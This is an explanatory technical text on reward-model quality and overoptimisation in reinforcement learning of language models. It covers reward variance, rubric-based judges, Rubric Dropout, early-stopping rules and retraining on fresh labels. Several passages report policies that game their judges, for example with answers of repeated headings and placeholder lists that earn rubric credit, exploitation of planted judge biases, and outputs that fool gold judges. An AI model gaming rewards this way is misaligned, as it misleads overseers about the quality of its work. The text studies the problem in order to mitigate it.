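In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Suppose three equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under one reward model and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 under another. Both models rank the answers identically, but the variance under the second is 1,600 times smaller, which makes the minimum time about 12 times longer.

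Multiplying all the scores by 40 would fix this example. Rescaling wouldn't help a reward model that gives clearly different scores to answers the policy almost never writes but nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Razin, Wang and their co-authors therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

The main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold model and five proxies trained to guide Pythia-2.8B. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers, with the rest from UltraFeedback. The experiment also included a version of the gold model with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. The table leaves out two of the five proxies.

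| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised it more than the gold model did. Across the five proxies and the squeezed model, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

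The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the only perfectly accurate model among these six is the squeezed one, which has the lowest variance by design. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. High variance makes the policy learn the reward model's mistakes faster, as well as its correct judgements.

How much variance matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores within its group, which would cancel a uniform squeezing of the scores for a prompt. A policy might therefore learn faster from the squeezed model under GRPO than under RLOO, the algorithm used in this experiment.

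Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so a single ranking of reward models can't show which one to use for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but it was too inaccurate for them to reach the highest gold reward.

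### Rewards from a written list of criteria

Developers often replace a single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Explicit criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the judge can still give credit wrongly, and the rubric can leave things out.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for overoptimisation using two pairs of training and test datasets. They trained some policies on medical prompts from RubricHub and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. They trained others on science prompts from RubricHub and tested them on 368 ResearchQA prompts absent from the training data. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

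The proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the training rewards. Every 20 steps, both it and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to the test prompts using the complete test rubrics. The gold judge costs 20 times as much per token, so scoring every training answer with it would have been expensive.

For Qwen3-8B on the medical test, the gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The proxy score rose to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

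If a judge scored every answer too high by the same amount, its curve would shift but keep its shape, so a fixed bias can't explain why the two curves move in opposite directions. Yang and his co-authors acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes, but their check of individual criteria makes the proxy judge the more likely source of error. At step 600, the proxy judge often credited criteria that the gold judge rejected, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria. Answers from late in training also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" despite having little content.

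On the science test, every answer the ordinary policy gave late in training reached the length limit, so part of that steep decline may come from answers being cut off.

Stronger judges solve only part of this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges with a panel of three frontier models and found that stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training, with no such growth under a strong judge. Yet judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, because the rubric omitted flaws that a reader would notice.

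A policy also can exploit a weakness only after encountering it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the judge. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies exploited six of eight such biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short training run without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound.

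### Rubric Dropout

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose hiding part of the rubric during training. At each step, their method removes a new random selection of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, since otherwise an answer could win merely because its criteria were easier.

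Suppose one answer leads its group on four criteria, and another has an equally large total lead from a single criterion, such as having neat headings. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed at each step, the second answer's lead disappears completely in half of the steps, while the first answer's disappears only when all four criteria are removed, in 1 of 16 steps. A trick that raises the score on only one criterion should therefore be harder for the policy to learn than writing generally better answers.

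On average, though, dropout reduces both leads by the same proportion, and GRPO then rescales them. The method makes the reward for the trick less steady but no smaller relative to other rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore present this account as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

The table gives gold scores in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Policy size | Peak without dropout | Later, without dropout | Later, 30% dropout | Later, 50% dropout |
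|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the later score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. No dropout rate was consistently best for the smaller policies, but the 8-billion-parameter policy did best at 50%. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered its medical score to 27.7%, below its score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

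Most of these figures come from one training run each, and the only setting that was run twice did not reproduce its gain. That setting, the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout, had the largest medical gain, 3.0 points, but its second run scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%. The largest policy's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points on the science test are about twice the difference between those two runs, so they are more convincing than the medical ones.

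The claim that dropout does not hurt performance on the training prompts also calls for caution. Rewards on those prompts stayed between 92% and 98%, about as high as without dropout, but they came from the proxy judge, and the experiment was designed to show that this judge's scores can be misleading.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of test and policy size. This advantage is also uncertain, because in the repeated setting Block Dropout led by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs, but ordinary dropout led by 1.1 in the earlier pair.

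### Stopping before the decline

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. On the science test, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout, about 10 points above its average later in training with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore have worked better than continuing to train with dropout, but a developer needs gold scores throughout training to find the peak. The highest of many noisy measurements also tends to be slightly too high, because selecting the highest score favours upward errors, as it does when choosing the best-scoring answer.

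*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a way to limit this effect. A developer gets gold scores for a few samples and uses them to choose how strongly to optimise against the imperfect reward. With fewer samples, the choice depends more on chance.

Karwowski and his co-authors derive a stopping rule that needs no gold scores during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and total reward rises steadily in one direction across it.

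In a simple example, a policy can adjust only two quantities, useful detail (at most 1) and padding (at most 2). The proxy is 2 × detail + padding, and the gold reward is 2 × detail − padding. Both quantities start at zero, and the policy follows the steepest increase in the proxy, so detail grows twice as fast as padding. When detail reaches its limit, padding is at 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the gold reward is 1.5. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy. When padding reaches its limit, the proxy is 4 and the gold reward is back at 0.

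The decline begins when the policy reaches the boundary of the set of achievable policies and can improve the proxy only by moving along it. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy less than before. The rule stops training when this gain per unit falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value, where θ is the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and the gold reward.

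In the example, the true angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 0.8. The relative gain is 1 at first and drops to 0.45 when detail reaches its limit, so the rule stops training at the gold peak. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34 and keep training past the peak.

Stopping early can also give up reward when the proxy is better than feared. If readers valued padding a little, with a gold reward of 2 × detail + 0.5 × padding, the same rule would stop at 2.25 when 3 was available. In experiments on grid worlds and other small simulated environments, the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when most runs would not have declined, so the rule best suits uses where a decline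 would be dangerous. Karwowski and colleagues did not test it on language models, for which the required calculations would be much harder.

### Fresh labels

Stopping leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. A developer can instead collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue. The fitted curve of Gao and colleagues gives an estimate of the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adding up the rounds gives

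R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term, βd ln k, is the gain from the new labels. With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, the gold reward is 0.98 with one round, 2.71 with two and 4.44 with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.73, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances add up. New labels also can't correct a fault that the labellers share, and they don't reduce the part of the error that α describes, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the effect of noise. *Checking the Checkers* describes training with reasoning judges in which the policy's answers eventually fooled the gold judge too.

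The experiment by Razin and colleagues, like the work on retraining judges, supports labelling the policy's own answers. A reward model trained only on those answers was 7.3 points more accurate on them than a model trained only on UltraFeedback, but 13.2 points less accurate on UltraFeedback's answers. A model trained on an equal mixture was only 2.0 points less accurate than the first model on the policy's answers and 0.4 points less accurate than the second on UltraFeedback's, so old comparisons are worth keeping when new ones are added.
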